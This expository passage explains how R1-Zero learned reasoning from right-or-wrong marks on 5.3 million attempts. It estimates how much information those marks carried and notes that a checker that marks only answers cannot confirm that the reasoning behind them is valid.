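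The marking program also gives the model very little information, which is the limit Turing saw in teaching by rewards alone. If each of R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts was marked right or wrong, the marks contained at most 5.3 million bits, or about two thirds of a megabyte. This is tiny compared with the text the base model was trained on, so most of what R1-Zero learned must have come from people's writing. But the basic rules of inference fit on a page, so the marks could in principle have carried enough information to teach them many times over.

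R1-Zero did not learn to reason from experience alone, because people had written the text it first learned from, chosen the problems and programmed the marking. But nobody had given it any rules for drawing conclusions, so in that sense its reasoning was learned. Unlike the proof checker that marked AlphaProof's work, the marking program checked only the answers, so it could not guarantee that the reasoning was valid.
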